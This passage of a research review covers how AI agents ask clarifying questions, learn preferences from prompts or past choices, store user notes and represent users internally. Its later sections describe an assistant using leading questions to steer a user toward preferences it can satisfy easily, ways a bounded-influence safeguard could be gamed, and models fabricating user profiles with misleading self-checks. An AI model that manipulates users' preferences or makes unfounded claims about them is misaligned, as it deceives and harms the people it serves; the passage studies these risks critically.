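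The gap is real but probably smaller than these figures suggest. The models also called many clear questions ambiguous, so some of their apparent awareness was a general tendency to answer "ambiguous". None of the models was newer than GPT-4.1, but more reasoning doesn't seem to solve the problem. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini asked for very little clarification at its higher reasoning settings, and apparently used the extra reasoning to improve its answer.

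Guessing does more damage when a model takes actions. For *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 48 computer tasks, such as setting directory permissions or producing a sales report, and made six versions of each in which the goal, the context or the constraints were vague or missing. They ran five models with four harnesses, the software that manages a model's context and tools, for a total of 20,160 runs. The table shows the average results in per cent. The last column estimates the results if every agent that asked a question had then received the full information.

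| What the agent lacked | Finished the task | Kept the constraints | Did both | Did both, if questions had been answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | – |
| The goal | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 36.6 |
| Context, such as which source to use | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 29.1 |
| The constraints | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 3.2 |

When a goal is missing, the agent often gets stuck and has a reason to ask. A missing constraint, like the missing lava penalty, doesn't stop the agent, so it finishes the task as often as it would with full instructions and rarely asks. The conditions in the bottom row are harsher than ordinary use, because Huang and colleagues scored agents on rules the agents had never seen and gave them tools that break those rules. Even so, comparing the rows suggests that agents ask when they are stuck, and that being stuck doesn't reliably indicate which missing information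 matters.

Agents also asked for clarification far more often with one harness (26.6 per cent of underspecified runs) than with the other three (8.5 to 10.7 per cent). Nobody answered the questions during the runs, so the gains in the last column are estimates.

### Whether they ask the right questions

Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, measured the value of questions directly. They built 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers or assigning nurses, in which a person knows things that the agent's records leave out. For each hidden fact $h$, a solver computes how badly the safest possible plan can turn out if the agent doesn't know whether $h$ holds:

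$$\Delta_h = \min_x \max\{\ell(x; \text{without } h),\ \ell(x; \text{with } h)\}$$

The loss $\ell$ is 0 for the best plan $x$ and 1 for one that nobody could carry out. If $\Delta_h$ is zero, some plan is best either way, so the agent doesn't need to ask. In a task with two vehicles, vehicle 1 can return as late as 11:40 according to the records, but it actually has to be back by 10:00. Not knowing the earlier deadline gives a $\Delta_h$ of 0.353. The fact that vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40 has a $\Delta_h$ of zero, even though it sounds just as important, because the same plan is best with or without it.

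A fact can have a large effect on profit and still not be worth asking about. In a task about blending sweets, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best blend is the same at either price. The true price of maltose changes the best blend, so the agent should ask about it.

Tang and colleagues paired facts that change the plan with lookalikes that don't, and tested four current models. The three that regularly asked questions uncovered 39 to 52 per cent of the useful facts and 32 to 41 per cent of the lookalikes. The fourth, GLM-5.3 Flash, asked almost nothing. On the larger tasks, the models no longer uncovered more of the useful facts than of the lookalikes. GPT-6.1 Sol, the strongest of the four, asked an average of 11.2 questions on most of the larger tasks and still learned only 37 per cent of the useful facts. Across all 43 tasks,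 58 per cent of its first plans would have been impossible to carry out, although it planned almost perfectly when it had all the facts at the start.

The test is harder than real work because the person answers only questions about specific objects. An agent that asks "Is anything unusual today?" gets no useful reply. Without this rule, one open question could reveal everything, and the test couldn't measure whether agents know what matters. In an office, though, that open question would often be the best one to ask, especially for learning about things the agent has never considered.

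In the same study, nineteen participants played the person who had the facts the agent lacked, across 79 sessions. When the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43 per cent of their replies rejected it or gave a hint without stating the fact needed to correct the plan. An ordinary simulated user did this in 7 per cent of replies. Research that relies on simulated users may therefore overestimate how much an agent learns from being corrected.

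### When a default is better than a question

In the lava example, asking was worth 10 points to a cautious robot. If Alice replies so slowly that waiting loses the robot 12 points, its expected score from asking is 3 − 12 = −9, so it should take the detour, which scores −7.

Her answer may also be worthless. If she has never heard of this terrain and picks one of the three answers at random, a robot that trusts her will drive into harmful lava two times in nine, while one that follows the cautious default never will. Even a careful answer may depend on how the robot phrased the question, and no answer can settle whether Alice's choices reflect her wishes or her mistakes without further assumptions about her.

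Each question also uses up some of her attention. In Soares's example, the main problem with asking about the wind is that nobody is still listening when the system asks the important question. A system that expects only a few answers should use defaults for minor matters, even when each question would be worth asking on its own.

It can be better to act first when mistakes are easy to undo. Suppose an assistant is 70 per cent sure that someone asking when a television series starts means the American broadcast. If the user loses 1 point by being asked a question and 2 by having to correct a wrong answer, answering at once loses an average of 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 points, so the assistant should answer. If it is about to buy a non-refundable ticket and a mistake would lose 20 points, acting at once loses an average of 6, so it should ask. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared several methods on a small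 Llama model, and theirs was the only one that needed less clarification overall, counting both questions and corrections, when users could correct answers afterwards. This reduction depends on corrections that contain the missing fact, which many of the people in Tang and colleagues' study left out.

A cautious default has to be safe wherever the robot uses it. Stopping when unsure works on Alice's lawn, but a robot that stops on a railway crossing to wait for her answer may be hit by a train. If she chose "stay put" as the default with only grass and dirt in mind, she is no more likely to have thought of trains than of lava.

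## Telling or showing an AI agent what one prefers

Alice wrote her robot a reward that left out lava, but she could instead have let it watch her choose routes. People who hand decisions to a language-model agent can likewise write a prompt or show the agent their past choices. A prompt can cover situations the person has never faced, whereas a handful of choices usually fits many different preferences. But people may be unable to put into words how they decide. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared the two methods for one kind of preference, people's attitude to financial risk.

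### Thirteen lotteries and a prompt

Between February and April 2026, 296 adults in the United States completed the experiment online. Ellis and Huang dropped six whose prompts said nothing about their preferences (one wrote "select A") and 23 who had pasted text into the prompt box and might not have written it themselves. The other 267 went through four steps:

1. They chose between two lotteries 13 times, with the help of summary figures such as each lottery's average payment.
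2. They wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose lotteries for them. They could look back at their choices and had to spend at least a minute on this.
3. They decided whether an agent should receive their choices or their instructions.
4. They made 13 new choices between similar lotteries.

Each step could affect how much participants were paid. A random draw picked one of four sets of answers to the new questions: the participant's own, those of an agent that had seen the earlier choices, those of an agent that had read the prompt, or those of the agent from step 3. The participant then played one lottery from that set. Participants earned $12 on average, including a fixed $5. When they made the new choices, they did not know that the researchers would score the agents against them, so they had no reason to stick to their own instructions.

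The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5. An agent's match rate is the share of a person's new choices that it predicted correctly.

| Basis for the predictions | Average match rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65 |
| Choices on two easy questions | 68 |
| The person's own prompt | 71 |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73 |
| All 13 choices | 74 |
| A standard economic model fitted to the 13 choices | 75 |

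An agent that knows nothing about someone already gets 65 per cent right, because people agree on many of these questions. The prompt adds 6 points and the choices add 9, so the three-point lead for choices is half the size of the prompt's entire gain. The highest achievable score is also below 100 per cent, since people don't always choose the same way twice.

The economic model in the last row is the noisily rational model again. It calculates the value $V$ of a lottery from a single number, $\rho$, that measures how much the person dislikes risk:

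$$P(\text{choose } A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta[V(A)-V(B)]}}, \qquad V = \sum_i p_i\,\frac{x_i^{1-\rho}}{1-\rho}$$

Here $p_i$ is the chance of winning $x_i$ dollars. The language model predicted people no better than this textbook formula.

The formula also shows how two choices can narrow the range of $\rho$. Suppose a woman takes a certain $30 over an 80 per cent chance of $40. If we ignore random errors, her $\rho$ must be above about 0.22. If she then gives up a certain $30 for an even chance of $100, it must be below about 0.42. A question in which one lottery is better in every respect would have taught the agent nothing, because people would answer it the same way whatever their $\rho$. In the experiment, choices on two of the harder questions were enough for the agent to match the prompt, but choices on two easy ones were not.

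### Why the prompts fell short

The prompts that Claude wrote from people's choices worked about as well as the choices themselves, so words can convey the information in those choices. Claude's prompts averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for people's. Claude used the words "expected" and "value" about seven times as often, while people wrote more about the "highest" prize and the "chance" of winning it.

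Ellis and Huang conclude that people have difficulty expressing their preferences in text. GPT-5.4 apparently has the same difficulty. When they repeated the analysis with that model, the main results held, but the prompts it wrote were no better than people's. When it read Claude's prompts instead of its own, it did as well as Claude. The two agents' match rates also tended to be closer for people whose prompts resembled Claude's in meaning, but this is weak evidence because the resemblance explains only about 1 per cent of the variation in the gap.

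Some preferences are harder to state than others. The experiment included questions built like this pair (the prizes here are made up):

| Question | Safer lottery | Riskier lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30 for certain | 80% chance of $40 |
| 2 | 25% chance of $30 | 20% chance of $40 |

The second question divides every chance of winning by four. This also divides both values of $V$ by four, so the formula predicts that someone who prefers the safer lottery in the first question will prefer it in the second. Yet people often switch, a pattern named after the economist Maurice Allais. Each participant could make up to four reversals of this general kind. For those who made none, prompts and choices worked about equally well. Each reversal was associated with a match rate 4.1 points lower for the prompt and 2.6 points lower for the choices. Perhaps people who value certainty for its own sake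 need an extra sentence in the prompt to say so, and don't think to write it.

Choices worked better for 46 per cent of participants and prompts for 28 per cent, with the rest tied. People could not tell which group they belonged to. Excluding ties, 56 per cent picked the better agent in step 3, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. An agent can use both choices and prompts, but must then decide which to follow when they conflict. Claude followed the prompt in 67 per cent of such cases and GPT-5.4 in 49 per cent. Ellis and Huang link this difference to the companies' training methods, which the experiment did not vary.

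### What lotteries leave out

The participants saw every prize and probability in the lotteries, but most purchases are more complicated. In Ellis and Huang's example, a traveller asks an agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets one with an extremely long layover. If all her past flights had short layovers, the agent could not learn from them how much she minds a long one, but she could tell it in one sentence of a prompt. The new lotteries also closely resembled the old ones, which favours an agent that learns from past choices. Prompts might work better than past choices in a more complicated setting.

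The experiment also treats whatever people chose in step 4 as what they wanted. If a woman takes the certain $30 and then switches to the riskier lottery, an agent that predicts both choices gets a perfect score, even if, on reflection, she would call one of them a mistake. The match rate therefore cannot detect the doughnut shop problem. Ellis and Huang accept that a person's true preferences may be unclear when temptation or a wish to make a good impression leads people to say one thing and do another.

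### Files about the user

Most assistants that remember their users keep notes in ordinary text. *MAPLE* (Piskala, 2026) divides the work into three jobs. Memory stores and retrieves information, learning draws conclusions from past conversations, and personalisation applies those conclusions to the next answer. In the paper's example, Sarah, an experienced engineer, and Marcus, a product manager, both ask what a transformer is. Sarah once gave a simplified explanation a thumbs-down, and Marcus asks follow-up questions whenever he meets jargon. After each conversation, a background process turns such signals into notes like "prefers code examples". When one of them asks a new question, the system retrieves the relevant notes and adds them to the model's context with the question, so Sarah gets an answer with code and Marcus gets one with an analogy.

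Sarah can read and correct these notes, which she couldn't do if the system had stored the lesson in the network's weights. But the notes contain guesses. Piskala points out that Sarah may skip introductions because she is short of time, not because she dislikes them. On his own benchmark, 75 per cent of the system's answers reflected the user's traits, compared with 45 per cent for an assistant with no memory. This comparison doesn't show that separating the three jobs caused the improvement.

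A note that suits conversation may be a poor basis for action. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Avatar Intelligence*, list newly announced personal agents, including Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots, that carry tasks forward between conversations. They argue that stored facts are brittle for such work because they cover only part of a person's life, depend on context and may contradict each other. Suppose a user promised weeks ago to attend a parent–teacher meeting, and a work trip now clashes with it. Neither "values family" nor "prefers early flights" tells the agent which to move. Wu and colleagues want it to look for a later departure and, if neither commitment can shift, to ask. (A note also has to be about the right person, which the memory systems in Bu and colleagues' tests got wrong.)

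### Rewards for one person at a time

A designer can also build the person into the reward model that trains an assistant or ranks its answers. An ordinary reward model gives an answer $y$ to a question $x$ one score for everybody. A personalised one also takes a description of the user, $u$:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x, u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-[r(x,y_1,u)-r(x,y_2,u)]}}$$

Suppose Sarah prefers code to an analogy nine times out of ten, and Marcus prefers the analogy just as often. If we pool equal numbers of their choices, each answer wins half the time, so an ordinary reward model learns a difference of zero between the two answers, which matches neither person's preferences. A model that includes $u$ can learn a difference of about 2.2 in favour of code for Sarah and 2.2 in favour of the analogy for Marcus.

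*Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) ranked language models separately for each of 115 active users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers, and found that the rankings varied substantially between users. The topics users asked about and their writing style helped predict which models they preferred.

Results on how to use such differences are mixed. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Kirk and colleagues in which people preferred answers from models fine-tuned on users' preference data to answers from models that only had user information in the prompt. But Piskala reports that on LaMP, an earlier benchmark, retrieving information about the user worked better than fine-tuning for many tasks. Fine-tuning also needs data that a new user hasn't yet provided. Until she does, the designer has to fill in $u$ from what the system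 knows about people like her.

### User attributes inside the network

An assistant with no stored information about a user may still represent some of her characteristics internally as it reads her messages. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Chen and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations of an open model, Llama-2-Chat-13B, to identify the user's age, gender, level of education and socioeconomic status. The probes were right 91 to 98 per cent of the time. A dashboard beside the chat window displayed the results, and one version let people change them to steer the model's replies.

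When people tried the dashboard, its accuracy rose steadily over a conversation for men but hardly improved for women. The model often got women's gender and education wrong. Chen and colleagues planned a broader sample to investigate this.

A later re-analysis, *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), questions what the original probes had found. It predicted the same attributes without a language model, using only counts of short runs of words and letters, and was right 91 to 98 per cent of the time from the user's messages alone. The users in the training conversations were role-played, which put plain cues into their wording. A probe could therefore score highly by picking up vocabulary that any model of text has to represent, even if the network inferred nothing about the person. The re-analysis does not rule out that Llama has a user model, but testing for one would require conversations in which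 the wording doesn't reveal the attribute.

Steering tests whether the network uses what a probe reads. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) compresses the activations of three small open models into a "user vector" from which probes can read 13 attributes almost as well as from the full activations. To make a model treat a beginner as an expert, one subtracts the average vector for beginners from the average for experts and adds the difference to the model's activations. If the answers then become more technical, the model was using that direction. But the direction may represent only technical vocabulary rather than expertise, and a beginner can pick up the jargon without being an expert.

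*Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) gave a model written profiles of readers. The profiles formed clear groups inside the network, and editing a profile moved it smoothly. But when the researchers labelled 1,500 readers by the genre they had reviewed most, the groups matched those labels no better than chance, and each contained about the same mixture of romance, crime and action readers. The network had sorted the profiles by their wording rather than by the readers' tastes.

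### Predicting a person or a type

Most benchmarks for personalised assistants use invented people. PersonaMem-v2, for example, hides the preferences of 200 personas in earlier conversations and tests for them with multiple-choice questions. ETAPP pairs 150 instructions with 32 profiles and tests whether an agent picks the right tools and settings for each. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) uses both, along with two other benchmarks. Such tests measure whether an agent can recover the preferences the designer wrote, but an invented person can't make a choice the designer didn't expect, as Ellis and Huang's participants could.

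Invented users can reveal when a model assumes too much. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) created 150 personas with 15 attributes each. It told 12 models three facts about each persona, typically an occupation and a hobby or two, gave them tasks that invited personalised answers, and checked 143,616 claims they made about the users. A model that knows only that a user is a nurse who gardens has no evidence about her diet, so any confident claim about it is fabricated. The study concludes that models fabricate profiles in this way and that their self-checks are misleading.

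Group averages can fill such gaps, at a price. Suppose 60 per cent of travellers in the consultant's age group prefer aisle seats. An assistant that books the aisle for all of them will beat a coin toss, and it will disappoint the same 40 per cent on every trip. Now suppose the consultant has twice chosen a window seat, and that people pick the seat they prefer nine times out of ten. The odds that she prefers the aisle are

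$$\frac{0.6}{0.4} \times \left(\frac{0.1}{0.9}\right)^2 \approx 0.019,$$

or a probability of about 2 per cent. Two choices of her own should count for far more than her age.

Language models do not always weigh the evidence like this. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) gave seven models demographic profiles and found that most of them treated the individual as a typical member of the group. Adding real conversation history partly corrected this, and helped most where the stereotyping was worst. The study recommends that assistants use a person's own history instead of demographic labels, and that benchmarks measure how much of the person's individuality the answers preserve instead of how well they fit the group.

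Demographic labels can still be useful. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models that take speech as input. The models often recognised a speaker's demographic group from the voice, but most failed to use it when explicitly asked for a tailored answer. Stating the group in words improved the tailoring but also strengthened the stereotypes.

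Even an accurate profile can narrow the options a person sees. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how many useful options a model included in its answers. GPT-5.4-mini included 86.5 per cent of them without personal information, 85.1 per cent when it retrieved memories, and 46.9 per cent with a user profile. If an assistant stops mentioning an option, such as a window seat, it will also stop learning whether its user would have chosen it.

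### Questions that change the answer

So far we have assumed that the person stays the same while the system learns about her. Soares warned that she might change, because a system can gain by making its operator's preferences easier to satisfy, and even asking her a clarifying question affects her.

Suppose the consultant's assistant doesn't know whether she would rather have a cheap seat or a quiet one, but there is an 80 per cent chance that she wants quiet. The assistant is good at finding cheap seats and poor at finding quiet ones, so a customer who wants a cheap seat would get a satisfaction of 9, and one who wants a quiet seat only 6. It can ask a neutral question, or it can ask, "Most travellers care about price. Do you?" The second question would lead half of those who want quiet to answer "price".

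| | Neutral question | Leading question |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that she answers "quiet" | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Expected score if her answer defines what she wants | 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 9 = 6.6 | 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 9 = 7.8 |
| Expected score if her answer is evidence of what she wanted before | 6.6 | 4.8 |

In the middle row, the assistant gains 1.2 points from the leading question without telling a lie. The forum post *optimisation in manipulating humans engineered fanatics vs yes men* describes this incentive in general terms. A system that maximises whatever goal people agree to has an incentive to steer them towards the goal on which it can score most easily. Which goal that is depends on the arbitrary units used for scoring. If the designer doubled all the scores for quiet seats, the neutral question would be worth 11.4 and the leading one 10.2, and the assistant would have an incentive to persuade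 price-minded customers to want quiet.

In the bottom row, the incentive disappears because the assistant knows how the leading question distorts answers. If she replies "price", it infers that she probably wanted quiet (the chance is two thirds), so it looks for a quiet seat and expects a score of 4, counting a seat of the wrong kind as zero. Its overall expectation is 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 4 = 4.8. The leading question now only destroys information. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, reports that manipulation of the learning process can be ruled out completely for agents that hold a probability distribution over utility functions, though nobody yet knew how to build a general agent of that kind.

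The remedy in the bottom row relies on an accurate model of how questions affect people. It also assumes that the consultant had a preference before the assistant asked. If she had never thought about noise on trains, she had no preference for the question to distort.

### Preferences built in conversation

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, draw on decades of psychology to argue that people form many preferences while interacting with others and with their tools. People view a medical treatment more favourably when told its survival rate than when told the equivalent death rate. They often value an option more after choosing it, especially if they had no strong preference to begin with. Preferences also come in layers, from passing wants through practical goals to a person's identity and values, and the layers can conflict.

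Their formal sketch makes the person part of what the system's actions change:

$$(x_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1}, b_{t+1}) \sim P(\cdot \mid x_t, \theta_t, b_t, a_t, m_t)$$

At time $t$, $x_t$ is the state of the world, $\theta_t$ the person's preferences, $b_t$ her beliefs and $a_t$ the system's action. The last term, $m_t$, is the way the system presents things, such as the wording of a question. In the standard theory of assistance, what the human wants stays fixed. Here it changes from step to step. The system tries to improve the person's well-being, but only in ways that respect five safeguards:

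- Inner coherence: it should not set her momentary wants against her longer-term commitments.
- Reflective endorsement: at the end of the period, she should approve of how things went.
- Bounded influence: her preferences should stay close to where they would have gone under some reference system.
- Epistemic integrity: factual errors that shape her preferences should not get worse.
- Empowerment: the less sure the system is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

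Reflective endorsement cannot work alone, because someone whom a system has successfully manipulated will approve of the result. Much therefore depends on bounded influence. Let $\Delta_t$ be the distance between her expected preferences at time $t$ under the actual system and under the reference. The safeguard requires

$$\sum_t \Delta_t \le B \quad\text{and}\quad \Delta_t \le \delta_{\max} \text{ at every } t.$$

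Suppose leading questions raise the weight the consultant gives to price from 0.2 to 0.6 over four days, by 0.1 a day, and that without them it would have stayed at 0.2. The daily distances are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, which add up to 1, so a limit of $B = 0.5$ would forbid this. The second condition is meant to limit the speed of change, but as written it caps the gap on any one day, so a limit of 0.4 would allow the whole shift to happen overnight. The formula also compares averages, so a system that tossed a coin and then pushed her hard towards price or equally hard towards quiet would leave the average unchanged and have a measured influence of zero.

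Both faults look repairable. Choosing the reference is harder, because it requires a judgement about which changes are good for people. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing a teaching system with a human tutor, and they point out that using no intervention as the reference would protect an addiction. They leave open how to represent the layers, measure the distances and set the limits. The system would also have to estimate what the consultant would have come to want under an assistant she never used, which her behaviour cannot directly show.

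A stricter rule would avoid some of these choices. Micah Carroll and colleagues, whose formal model Kanwal and Tran build on, consider allowing only policies that are at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person might have. Doing nothing always passes this test, and Kanwal and Tran expect that often nothing else would. Carroll and colleagues also show that existing methods implicitly favour the preferences people have at particular times. Inverse reinforcement learning prioritises the preferences people had when they demonstrated a task, while learning from human feedback prioritises those they have afterwards.

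### Influence in real assistants

Kanwal and Tran's article contains no experiment, and most of its evidence about digital influence comes from social media and recommender systems. The five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind is more relevant. In it, 992 people talked with a chatbot each day about a topic to do with personal relationships. The chatbot had summaries of its earlier conversations with one group, profiles of the second group based on a long questionnaire, and no information about the third.

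Over the five days, all three groups felt increasingly close to the chatbot and rated it as more competent and useful. They also became more accepting of people seeking friendship from chatbots or telling them intimate things. Personalisation made no detectable difference to how close people felt or to how many impossible suggestions they accepted in a test of over-reliance. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't separate the effect of the conversations from that of answering the same questions every day.

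After the first day, people with a personalised chatbot did say they were less inclined than the control group to follow its advice. The chatbot with a memory had nothing to remember yet, so Akbulut and colleagues suspect that its instructions to personalise, which the control version lacked, caused the difference. Over the following days, the rate at which people shared personal details grew faster among those using the chatbot with a memory than in the control group, although they didn't report being more open. This result was exploratory and, unlike the main results, wasn't corrected for multiple tests. If it holds up, remembering what users say leads them to say more, which gives the system more to learn from.

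Akbulut and colleagues review research on persuasion, which has similar findings on personalisation. A 2024 study by Matz and colleagues found that messages from ChatGPT were more persuasive when they matched the reader's psychological profile. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring political arguments to a person, even with a personalised reward model, had a small effect compared with the effects of the model's size, training and rhetorical strategy. An assistant may therefore be able to change what people want without knowing much about them.

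These studies don't test Soares's worry directly, because none of them varied whether a system scored higher when its users were easier to satisfy. Ellis and Huang's lotteries would suit such a test. Researchers could measure people's attitude to risk, then have one group spend five days with an agent that scores higher when its user likes safe bets, and a second group with an agent that scores the same either way. If the first group ended up more cautious than the second, the agent would have changed the preference it was supposed to learn.
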